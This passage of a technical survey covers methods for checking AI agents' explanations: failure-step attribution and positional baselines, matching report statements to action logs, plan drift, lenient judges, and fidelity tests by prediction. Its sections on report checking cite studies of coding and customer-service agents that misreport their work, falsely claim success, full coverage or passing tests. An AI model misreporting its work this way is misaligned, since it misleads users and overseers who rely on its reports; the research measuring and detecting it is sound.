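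The 11% share does not hold for all agents, because the share varies with the tasks and with how it is defined. In the larger collection, it was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks, with the same underlying model. In a newer version of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 had a confirmed decisive step in 63% of retail failures and 87% of telecom failures. For a coding agent, the share was 8% if the known repair had to make the tests pass again, and 52% if an episode counted as lost once that repair no longer fitted the edited files. A benchmark should therefore report this share along with its definition.

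The convention also makes judges look worse than they are. In the 32 longer failures of one set, GPT-4o matched the label only six times and chose one of the first two steps 18 times, apparently because it was looking for where the trouble began. Naagarajan and Streif changed the prompt for another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, to explain that the label for an omission marks the point where the agent gives up. This change alone raised its accuracy on the same logs from 41% to 85% in one set and from 5% to 31% in another, although the last-step rule still did better on both.

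### Positional lift

A positional baseline is a rule that names a step by its place in the log, without reading the content. Naagarajan and Streif use three, which always name the first, the middle or the last step. They then report a method's gain over the best of these, which they call positional lift:

$$L = \mathrm{Acc}(f) - A_{\mathrm{pos}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(f)$ is the step accuracy of the method $f$, and $A_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best positional baseline on the same logs. Choosing the best rule on the same logs used to score it would slightly overstate its accuracy. As a check, they chose the rule on a random half of the logs, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over 2,000 splits.

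Imagine 100 failed episodes, 70 of which have their label on the last step. A judge names the right step in 70. The last-step rule also scores 70%, so

$$L = 0.70 - 0.70 = 0$$

The judge's 70% accuracy isn't evidence that it can find causes, because someone could match it without opening a log by always choosing the last step. But a lift of zero doesn't prove that the judge ignored the logs. It might have found 45 of the 70 causes that were last steps and 25 of the 30 that were earlier steps, all of which the last-step rule would have missed. Reporting accuracy separately for those 30 would show whether it did.

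Several published methods keep a clear advantage after the correction. Naagarajan and Streif recalculated results on Who&When, where the best positional baseline is to pick the first step in short logs (15.9%) and the last step in long ones (12.1%). Besides AgenTracer, they included RAFFLES, which proposes a fault and repeatedly checks and refines the proposal; CORRECT, which retrieves error patterns from earlier labelled failures; and CHIEF, which builds a causal graph from the log. "Uncertain" in the table means the 95% interval for the lift includes zero.

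| Method | Accuracy, short logs | Lift in points | Accuracy, long logs | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7 | 27.6% | +15.5 |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% | +27.0 | 20.7% | +8.6, uncertain |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | +22.2 | 17.2% | +5.1, uncertain |
| CHIEF | – | – | 29.3% | +17.2 |
| Best result of Zhang and colleagues | 25.4% | +9.5, uncertain | 8.6% | −3.4, uncertain |

Ordinary prompted judges can also do well after the correction. On written solutions to maths problems, where the label marks the first wrong step and position alone does little to predict it, two such judges beat the best positional baseline by 9 to 33 points. On agent logs, none of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests.

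Three simple rules set a modest baseline. Always naming the second step scores 26% on the short Who&When logs, ten percentage points more than always naming the first. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT beat this score, as do the commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested. The whole-log judges in Jin and colleagues' comparison score 22 to 27%, which gives them practically no advantage over the second-step rule.

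Trained methods need this comparison most, because they can learn where labels tend to fall. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the failing step from the internal activations of small language models. On the short logs, the probe for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was right in 48% of cases, while the best prompt was right in 14% with the same model. They conclude that the models encode the answer but don't output it. The position of the labels cannot explain all of this accuracy, since the probes scored 37 to 48% on the short logs. On the long logs, the evidence is much weaker, because the probes found the step in about 5 to 8 of 28 cases and always naming the ninth step would find it in about 4.

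### Other errors by judges

Before looking for a cause, a judge may have to decide whether the episode failed. Judges can be too lenient, especially when they rely too heavily on the agent's own report, but they can also be far too severe. Naagarajan and Streif found that Mistral-Small-24B labelled 99% of 660 episodes as failures, although 64 had succeeded. They then used the probability that the model assigned to failure as a score. When a failed episode was paired at random with a successful one, the failed episode scored higher in only 43% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 72% for counting the steps. The judge probably did badly because success depended on the database, which it could not inspect, and because a successful episode can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

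Comparing the agent's internal activations with those from successful episodes worked better, ordering 79% of pairs correctly. Combined with two other signals, this comparison caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successes. If 50 of 1,000 episodes fail, the combined detector would flag about 32 failures and 95 successes, so it is better suited to choosing episodes for review than to replacing the review.

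Small technical details can greatly lower a judge's score. Naagarajan and Streif ran the original Who&When software with a 7-billion-parameter model. In the step-by-step procedure, the software counts a reply as a yes only if it begins with a particular phrase. The model often began its replies differently or flagged nothing, and its accuracy on the short logs was 4%, compared with a published 25.5% for a stronger model.

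Long logs remain difficult for judges, particularly when the error comes early. On TraceElephant's Magentic-One logs, judges found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of an episode but only 8% of those in the first third. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggests that early planning errors stay invisible until a later step fails. Some logs are also too long for a model to read at once, so *SAFARI* gives the judge tools to search the log and read parts of it, and a memory for what it has found.

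Finally, the answer key may be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 26 of the 58 long Who&When logs contain the same software crash. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, and the experiment's script then usually printed a final answer that no agent had written. In the 25 episodes that ended this way, the agent labelled as responsible is the coordinating agent four times and another agent, mostly the one that browses the web, 21 times. A judge that correctly blamed the software for the final answer would get no credit.

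## Matching an explanation's statements to the action log

Checking whether an agent did what it says it did is easier than naming the decisive step, which requires a judgement about causes. A checker can compare each statement in the agent's report with the log. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real coding sessions and reports 16,118 cases in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these cases, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time, although objections became rarer overall.

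### Splitting, matching and scoring

The first step is to split the agent's explanation into statements that can each be true or false on their own. A person or a language model then sorts them into actions ("I opened the order"), non-actions ("I did not change the order") and outcomes ("The customer has the right amount").

Next, software links statements to log entries by rule. If a statement names a file or a command, the software looks for the first entry whose target contains that name. A statement that the agent did not do something passes if no entry touches the named target. Statements that the software cannot match by rule go to a model judge, together with the log.

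The support rate is the share of statements that the log supports. Omission is the share of logged actions that no statement mentions. If $L$ is the set of actions in the log and $M$ is the set of those that at least one statement matches, then

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{|M|}{|L|}$$

The log supports two of the refund agent's four statements, "opened the order" and "issued the refund", but not "read the current policy" or "verified the amount". The support rate is therefore 2/4, or 50%. The explanation leaves out five of the seven logged actions (opening the ticket, searching the policies, opening the outdated policy, calculating the amount and sending the email), so the omission rate is 5/7, or about 71%.

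These numbers depend on what counts as a match. If a false description of an action still counts as mentioning it, then "read the current policy" mentions action 4, "verified the amount" mentions action 5, and the omission rate falls to 3/7. A rule that searched only for the word "policy" would cause a worse error, because it would match "read the current policy" to action 4 and mark that false statement as supported.

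Recoverability measures how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. A reader, usually a language model, sees only the report and lists the types of action it implies, such as reading, writing or running a command. Software then compares the list with the log. If the list has $n$ entries, the log has $m$, and $k$ of them can be paired by type, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n + m}$$

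A score of 1 means that the list contains the right number of actions of every type. Recoverability does not measure whether a statement is true. For example, reading the current policy and reading an outdated one are the same type of action, so the refund agent's false statement would raise the score.

### Statements that the log cannot settle

The records neither support nor contradict some statements, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. The third matters most for statements that something always or never happens. One unapproved external email is enough to contradict "A person approves every external email", but supporting it requires evidence that the records include every external email. That evidence has to come from a record the agent does not write, such as the mail gateway's log.

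The same applies to statements about what the agent did not do. If the refund agent had written "I did not contact the customer", action 7 would contradict it. "I paid the customer only once" is harder to support, because the harness's log might be missing a second payment. SWE-agent's logs, for example, have gaps. The payment provider's records would be better evidence.

An action log can also be missing work that the agent delegated to subagents, because some harnesses store subagents' actions in separate files. Smyth and colleagues collected these files before measuring what each agent had read. Without them, a checker could reject a true statement about a file that a subagent had opened.

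Statements that the log can neither confirm nor refute are common enough to count separately. Yang and colleagues examined 395 disputed claims by coding agents and left 56 unresolved because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work. Solozobov (2026) likewise argues in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* that a check must be able to return "insufficient evidence". Counting such statements as false in a support rate makes the agent look worse than the evidence warrants, and leaving them out without saying so hides how many could not be checked.

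### What the reports of 5,851 sessions leave out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich applied these measures to 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents, with 355,942 logged actions. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report and had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the statements. About 63% of the statements were about actions, 32% about outcomes and 5% about non-actions. Rules settled 45%, and a model judged nearly all the others.

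Mean omission was 0.906, so on average about one action in eleven appeared in the report. Mean recoverability was 0.202. After adjusting for session and report length, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report is a poor warning sign of such changes.

Both averages largely reflect how short the reports are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich link each statement to at most one action, so "I updated the five configuration files" counts as mentioning a single edit. The median report contained four statements and the median session 59 actions. At those lengths, omission is at least 1 − 4/59 = 0.93, however honest and well chosen the statements are. The observed median was 0.949. Recoverability has a similar limit. A reader who correctly infers one action from each of four statements scores 2 × 4/(4 + 59)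 = 0.13, close to the observed median of 0.143.

The last message is also compared with the log of the whole session. Claude Code produced 83% of these sessions. Tang and colleagues, whose data overlap with this dataset, found a median of five user messages per Claude Code session. A developer who makes five requests may get five reports, and the last need not repeat the other four. Omission would probably be lower if each report were compared only with the work done since the previous one.

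The method costs between 2 and 3 cents per session at the earlier assumed price of 2 dollars per million tokens. This assumes that each of 59 actions takes 100 tokens and that two of the four statements go to a judge, which then reads about 12,000 tokens.

### Measuring drift toward the plan

Coding agents often say what they are going to do before they do it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these stated plans with the log and the report to see whether an agent that departs from its plan later describes the plan instead of what it did.

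They first turned the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ into sequences of six action types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, organising work, and other. They compared sequences by their longest common subsequence, written LCS, which is the longest series of types that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is the share of the plan that the log does not contain in order:

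$$\mathrm{Div} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

The drift measure, which they call the repair index, asks whether more of the report fits the plan or the log:

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

The repair index ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and makes two edits but runs no tests, then reports that it read, edited and tested. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 1/3. All three parts of the report fit the plan and two fit the log, so the repair index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

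Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Where agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the relationship.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic, however. When divergence is zero, the log contains the entire plan in order, so any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log, and the index cannot be positive whatever the agent writes. How actions are sorted into types could also contribute. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classified plans and reports by their wording, but log entries by tool and command. If the wording of a step suggests a different type from the command that carries it out, the log will appear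 to differ from both the plan and the report. Researchers could measure these effects by replacing each report with one from another session and seeing how much of the correlation remains. Even a real drift would concern only the types and order of actions, and would not show that a particular statement was false or that the agent meant to mislead.

### When the judge accepts too much

The support rate depends heavily on the judge. To test their judge, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sampled 99 statements from across its different verdicts. They checked by hand, without seeing the verdicts, whether an action in the log supported each statement.

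| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The judge marked 67% of the 99 statements as supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding. The two sets of labels matched on 55 statements, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.262). The judge's errors mostly favoured the agent. Only 29 of the 66 statements it accepted were also accepted in the hand coding, while 26 of the 33 it rejected were also rejected there.

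An earlier attempt with three labels had gone no better, with a kappa of 0.106 and 77% of the hand labels "partial". This suggests that many of the statements were hard to judge. A second person coding the same sample would have helped to separate the judge's mistakes from real ambiguity. Over all the sessions, the procedure rated 35.3% of statements unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich regard this figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. They still rely on their measure of omission, because a judge that accepts too many matches can only make reports look more complete than they are.

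A stronger model with more specific instructions can do much better. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra. It checks a report claim by claim, using a catalogue of the kinds of errors found in earlier reports. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87% of the claims that people had labelled unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. FaithDetector's results work out to a kappa of roughly 0.86. Its kappa might differ on the 99 statements above, because the test left out claims that the annotators could not resolve, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector.

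Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring too much evidence. One agent reported that an installation command had generated a certain file. The log showed that the file was absent before the command and that the command succeeded. The annotators accepted the file as a normal result of the command, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. A checking guideline should specify which standard applies.

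Another way to reduce the judge's errors is to give it less to decide. Smyth and colleagues used software to work out which files each agent had read. They gave the judge that result and the agent's report, but not the log, and it only had to decide what the agent had claimed about its coverage. This works when software can establish the relevant fact, as it can for opened files.

### Explanations that point to log entries

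Vineis and colleagues build an explanation from the log in a form that is easier to check, rather than checking a finished one. A language model first breaks the user's task into requirements. At each step, it proposes answers to two questions: whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and whether the log contains evidence that it is. Every positive answer must include a pointer to a log entry. Ordinary software discards pointers to entries that are missing or of the wrong kind, then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and assigns a label. A model then writes a prose explanation from the resulting structured report.

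For the refund agent, one requirement would be to find the current policy. The agent treats this requirement as met when it calculates the amount in action 5, although it has opened only an outdated policy. The correct label is "ungrounded", meaning that the agent acted as if it had evidence that the log does not contain. Requiring a pointer to a log entry would not by itself prevent a mistake here, because action 4 is a real entry of the right kind. The method therefore also has an optional check of whether the entry's content establishes the requirement.

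To test the structured reports, human annotators read 32 logs and recorded what happened in the same format. A report's score was the share of the annotators' entries that it reproduced without error. The method averaged 0.816. The same language model, when asked to fill in the whole format in one go, averaged 0.061, and 74% of its reports scored zero. The method did worse on logs from an outside collection (0.644) than on logs from the two agents the researchers had built (0.842 and 0.904).

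The score of 0.061 can understate how much of what the model wrote was true, because an entry with one wrong label or pointer scores zero even if the rest is right. When Vineis and colleagues turned the low-scoring reports into prose, human raters considered 87% of the explanations at least partly faithful to the log. The figure was 100% for explanations based on the method's own reports and about half for those written directly from the log. Organising the material by requirement and step therefore seems to help even when the details are wrong, while the pointers and software checks account for the large improvement in the structured reports themselves.

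A model judge also rated the explanations. The table compares its ratings with the human ones. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Rating | Agreement | Weighted kappa | Human rejections shared by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 74% | 0.63 | 14 of 16 |
| Completeness | 79% | 0.28 | 9 of 25 |
| Language | 84% | 0.52 | 7 of 16 |
| Overall quality | 67% | 0.41 | 11 of 33 |

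The judge detected most unfaithful explanations but few incomplete ones. It overrated explanations written directly from the log in particular, rating the overall quality of 83% of them positively, compared with 22% for the human raters. The faithfulness result needs some caution, because the human raters compared the explanations with the original log, while the judge compared them with the structured report that the method had produced. The judge accepted only 48% of the explanations based on the model's one-step reports, whereas the human raters accepted 87%. It may have penalised differences from the method's report as well as differences from the log.

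### When an omission misleads

A report without omissions would be as long as the log, and few people would want to read it. Some omissions are harmless, such as the refund agent's failure to mention that it had opened the ticket. The omission measure counts this the same as the agent's failure to mention the outdated policy, even though knowing about the policy would have led the reader to check the amount.

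It would be better to calculate omission separately for actions with serious consequences, because a report that mentions one action in eleven may be adequate if it includes all of the serious ones. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, 1,148 actions (0.3%) matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

An omission can also mislead because of what the user asked for. Someone who asks for a review of every file will assume there were no gaps if the agent mentions none. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and counted how many the agents reported. Agents that had opened every file missed 32% of the defects, those that left a gap unmentioned missed 42%, and those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

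Support rate and omission need to be read together. If the refund agent had written only "I opened the order", its support rate would have been 100%, even though it left out six of its seven actions. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage this kind of report. They suggest scoring an accurate report against both an overstated one and an overly cautious one, all describing the same work.

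### Outcome statements need a verifying action

The statement "All tests pass" describes a result, so the log must contain a command that ran the tests and output showing that they passed. Even a good edit to the program cannot support the statement on its own. The agent must also have run the tests on the final version of the program, and the run must include all the tests the statement refers to.

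Agents fall short on each of these points. Some never run the check, like the agent mentioned earlier that only searched the test files. Others misread the output. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that filtered a code checker's output down to a line with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none), then reported "All clean." The line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found errors. In another session, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

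A subtler problem arises when an agent runs the right test but edits the file afterwards. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares final reports with the logs. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. A checker that looked only for a successful run would have accepted the statement, so it also has to confirm that no relevant edit came later. The records contradicted nine reports in this comparison, all of them claims of completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Checkers with limited time should therefore start with claims of success.

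*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that turns a session into a graph, with one kind of link from a change to the step that checked it and another from evidence to the claim it supports. A reviewer can start at the claim "All tests pass" and follow the links back to the test output. A model chooses the links, so the reviewer still has to open the linked entries and judge whether the links are right.

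A checker can sometimes inspect the result directly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the final state of the simulated systems they worked in. In customer-service tasks, agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline episodes and 48% of failed retail episodes. For the refund agent, the payment record would show 20 euros, so a checker could refute "The customer has the right amount" without reading the log. But a correct final state would not support "I verified the amount", because an agent can arrive at the right amount without checking it.

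### Why a match does not establish a cause

The sentence "The refund was wrong because the agent opened an outdated policy" states two facts and claims that one caused the other. The log confirms that the agent opened the policy, and the payment record and current policy confirm that the refund was wrong, but no log entry shows the causal link. A judge that grades the sentence as a whole may still mark it as supported because it can find evidence for both facts. It is safer to classify causal statements separately and leave them undecided until someone has tested them.

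Of 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 25 presented a cause that the evidence did not establish. One agent, investigating why an application played no sound, reported that a particular component carried no audio data, although its observations had not singled out that component. A replacement for the playback code compiled, which showed only that the new code could be built. Later, bypassing the wider audio system restored the sound, but this did not show which bypassed part was at fault.

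Even if the refund agent listed all seven actions accurately, with a support rate of 100% and no omissions, the list would not show whether the agent took the 20-euro amount from the outdated policy or from the customer's ticket. The label "ungrounded" would not show this either, because the agent never found the current policy and the label would be correct in both cases.

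## Scoring an explanation by prediction and by removal

An accurate list of the refund agent's actions doesn't show how it arrived at 20 euros. But an explanation of the amount implies what the agent would do in other situations, and anyone who can run the agent can check that. If the amount in the policy document it opens is changed to 12 euros, the agent should pay 12 euros if it takes the amount from the document, but should still pay 20 euros if it copies the customer's request.

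A fidelity score measures how closely an explanation, or a simple model built from it, agrees with the agent's behaviour. In a prediction test, a person, a language model or a simple program uses the explanation to predict the agent's choices, and researchers compare those predictions with its real choices. In a removal test, researchers delete or scramble whatever is important according to the explanation and measure how much the agent's action or reward changes. Most of these scores come from research on reinforcement learning, where an agent's decision rule is called its policy. A program can query a policy thousands of times with little computation.

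### Counting matching actions

The simplest prediction score is action agreement. Someone turns the explanation into a substitute for the agent, such as a short list of rules, gives both the same situations and counts how often they choose the same action:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of situations, $\pi(s_i)$ is the agent's action in situation $s_i$, and $\hat{\pi}(s_i)$ is the substitute's action. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't.

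Suppose the refund agent has handled 100 tickets and always pays what the customer asks for. In 90 of them, the document it opened happens to give the same amount. Someone wrongly explains that the agent pays the amount in the document. A substitute built on that rule matches the agent 90 times, so $A = 0.90$. If the outdated document also gave 20 euros, the wrong refund is one of the 90 matches. The mistake shows only in the other ten tickets, all of which the substitute gets wrong. It is therefore worth calculating agreement separately for situations where rival explanations predict different actions.

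Agreement on single actions also overstates how well a substitute reproduces whole episodes. If the substitute matches the agent on 98% of steps and the mismatches are independent, the probability that it matches all 50 steps of an episode is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. After one mismatch, it may also reach situations the agent would never have reached. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) reports that explanations based on simplified substitute policies are often inconsistent with the agent's behaviour.

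### Building a second agent from a policy graph

A policy graph is an explanation that can easily be turned into a substitute for the agent. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a network in which each node is a simplified situation, defined by a few yes-or-no statements such as "the pole is falling to the left". Each link gives the probability that the agent, starting from one node, takes a certain action and ends up in a certain next node. Researchers estimate these probabilities by watching the agent and counting how often each action and outcome occurs, so they don't need access to its internal workings.

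The second agent looks up the current node and takes the action that the original took there most often. Its action agreement on the recorded steps follows directly from the counts. If $c(n,a)$ is the number of times the agent took action $a$ in node $n$, and $N$ is the total number of steps, then

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \max_{a}\, c(n,a)$$

Suppose a graph groups 1,000 recorded steps into two nodes. The agent pushed right in 540 of the 600 steps in one node and in 240 of the 400 steps in the other. The second agent would push right in both nodes, so $A = (540 + 240)/1000 = 0.78$. If another yes-or-no statement splits the less predictable node into one with 210 pushes to the right in 220 steps and one with 150 pushes to the left in 180 steps, agreement rises to $(540 + 210 + 150)/1000 = 0.90$, but the reader has another node to understand. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat this as a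 general conflict between reliable and understandable explanations. They point out that the most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code.

In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao built such second agents for CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. They trained 105 agents for different lengths of time, recorded 2,000 runs of each and made a graph from the recordings.

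Their first graphs used ten yes-or-no statements from earlier work, and the agents built from them often dropped the pole or ran off the track. The researchers suspected that the statements could not describe a pole that leans to one side but stays steady because the cart is moving. Adding two statements fixed the problem. The earlier work had checked its explanations against sentences written by human experts, which had not exposed the gap.

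They then ran the original agents, the graph-based agents and several mixtures on the same random starting situations.

| What chooses the action at each step | Runs in which the pole stayed up |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 78.65% |
| Agent built from the graph | 78.16% |
| One of these two, picked at random | 72.95% |
| Original agent or a random action, picked at random | 5.54% |
| Random action | 0.00% |

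The original and graph-based agents have almost identical success rates, and the graph's actions disrupt the original agent far less than random ones do. But the two agents match much less closely in individual runs. The rank correlation between them was only 0.26 for the average movement of the cart, which depends most directly on the agent's actions, and 0.55 for the movement of the pole. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph gives a rough account of the agent's general strategy but may not explain every run precisely.

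Among agents with 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, the graph-based versions succeeded in more than 80% of runs and the originals in fewer. Climent and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph generalises well, but it also makes the graph less useful for explaining failures. Both agents faced the same situations, so the graph-based one must have succeeded in some runs where the original failed. In those runs, the graph does not reproduce the behaviour that led to the failure.

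### Turning an explanation into predictions about edited situations

Most explanations are written in prose, so a program cannot run them in place of the agent. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model derive predictions from the text. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, uses Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained three agents with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Two of them may take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain them.

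The benchmark contains 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a situation and a question such as "Why does the model collect wood?" or "When will the model sleep?" Scoring works as follows:

1. The method under test writes an explanation that answers the question.
2. An evaluator, the language model Qwen3-32B, derives five predictions from the explanation. Each consists of a statement from the explanation, an edit to the situation and the action that should follow.
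3. Software makes each edit, for example by putting six pieces of wood in the inventory, and runs the agent's policy on the edited situation.
4. A prediction is correct if the policy chooses exactly the predicted action. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions.

If two of the five predictions come true, the explanation scores 0.4. The evaluator proposes the tests but does not decide whether the agent passes them, so a convincing style cannot directly raise the score.

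Kim and colleagues used the benchmark to test FAX (Faithful Agentic XAI, or explainable AI), their own method for writing explanations. A language model first consults several analysis tools and writes a draft. It then splits the draft into statements and tests doubtful ones with up to three queries each. To test the statement that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, for example, the model could remove the iron from the map and see whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. In the final version, the model removes or corrects statements that fail, and removes or qualifies those that remain unclear.

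The table gives average scores over three runs. The evaluator model also rated informativeness and fluency.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Draft based on tools, no testing | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
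| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The plain language model's explanations were almost perfectly fluent, but only 14% of the predictions made from them came true, which shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The best alternative to FAX was the tools' raw output, without any prose.

To test whether rewriting alone improved the drafts, the researchers asked the model to reconsider the same drafts without testing them. These versions scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts, while FAX scored 0.40 and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. FAX's score was lower than the 0.46 in the table because the evaluator had derived a new set of predictions. With a smaller evaluator, FAX fell to 0.28 and the next-best method scored 0.17. Because the scores depend on the evaluator, the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers.

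The score depends on the evaluator as well as the explanation, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements are true. For example, an explanation may correctly state that the agent collects wood because it has none, but the evaluator still has to work out which action the agent would take with a full inventory, and it can get this wrong. The evaluator may also request an edit that is impossible or too vague.

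The test may favour FAX somewhat because FAX queries the policy on edited situations while writing explanations, and the benchmark then scores explanations on edited situations. If an explanation reports the result of an edit, the evaluator can repeat that result as its prediction. In a separate test on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave such copied predictions only 30% of the normal weight, but in Crafter they counted every correct prediction in full. They acknowledge that they did not test a version that makes equally many queries without aiming them at particular statements.

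FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, 2.6 times as many as the same procedure without testing. At the price assumed earlier, 2 dollars per million tokens, each question costs about 8 cents.

### Accurate predictions that cover very little

The Crafter score measures what Kim and colleagues call precision, the share of an explanation's predictions that come true. It does not measure how much of the agent's behaviour the explanation covers. The explanation "The agent sleeps when it has no energy left" might get a perfect score without explaining why the agent made a pickaxe.

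Suppose a researcher tests two explanations of an agent's behaviour on the same 100 situations. The first yields a prediction for 20 of them and is right in 18, so its precision is 90% and its coverage is 20%. The second yields a prediction for 80 and is right in 56, so its precision is 70% and its coverage is 80%. Which is better depends on the purpose. For example, someone who wants to understand one particular decision needs an explanation that covers that decision, even if it covers few others.

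In the Crafter benchmark, the tests for each explanation are generated from that explanation, so one that claims little may face easier tests. The informativeness rating is meant to reveal this, but it is a weak substitute for coverage because the evaluator is told to judge how confident a reader would feel about predicting the agent, regardless of whether the explanation is correct. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test situations for all explanations, which would make the scores easier to compare.

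### Predicting the agent without the explanation

A reader who already knows the subject can often predict an agent without any explanation. Kim and colleagues showed this with three simpler models that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending from tables of personal data. The evaluator had to predict whether an edit would raise or lower the model's estimate, so guessing would score 0.5. Explanations by a plain language model with no access to these models scored 0.74, while FAX scored 0.70. The model under test had learned that high blood glucose suggests diabetes, and the language model had presumably learned the same.

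The researchers then removed the most important feature, such as glucose, from each dataset and retrained the models. General knowledge would still suggest that this feature mattered, but the models could no longer use it. The plain language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's results table, or 0.68 according to its text, while FAX's was almost unchanged at 0.71. Retraining also changes a model in other ways, so Kim and colleagues regard the comparison as a diagnostic rather than proof.

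Hiding the subject is another way to control for prior knowledge. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, asked three language models to explain 44 failures in Lunar Lander, a well-known simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. In one version, they removed the simulation's name and reversed the order of the numbers describing the spacecraft. The explanations were about as good as before or slightly better, which suggests that the models were not just reciting what they had read about the simulation. However, this evidence comes from GPT-5's ratings, which one of the researchers checked, not from successful predictions about the agent.

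The most direct control is to have the same reader make the predictions without an explanation. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) includes this control in its tests of AXIS, a method for explaining the behaviour of simulated self-driving cars. In AXIS, a language model queries a driving simulator for up to ten rounds, then writes an explanation from the results. The queries can simulate what would have happened if a car had turned, or if another car had not been there.

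The researchers used ten driving scenarios and had five language models write explanations, both with AXIS and from the initial description alone. Claude 3.5 then read each explanation and predicted the car's goal and its next action. Without an explanation, it correctly predicted the goal in 56% of cases and the next action in 53%.

| Model writing the explanation | Goal, model alone | Goal, with AXIS | Next action, model alone | Next action, with AXIS |
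|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

With explanations the models wrote alone, the evaluator's accuracy averaged 52% for the goal and 53% for the next action, so it would have done just as well without them. With AXIS, its accuracy averaged 66% and 57%. The improvement is fairly clear for goals but doubtful for actions, where three of the five models did worse.

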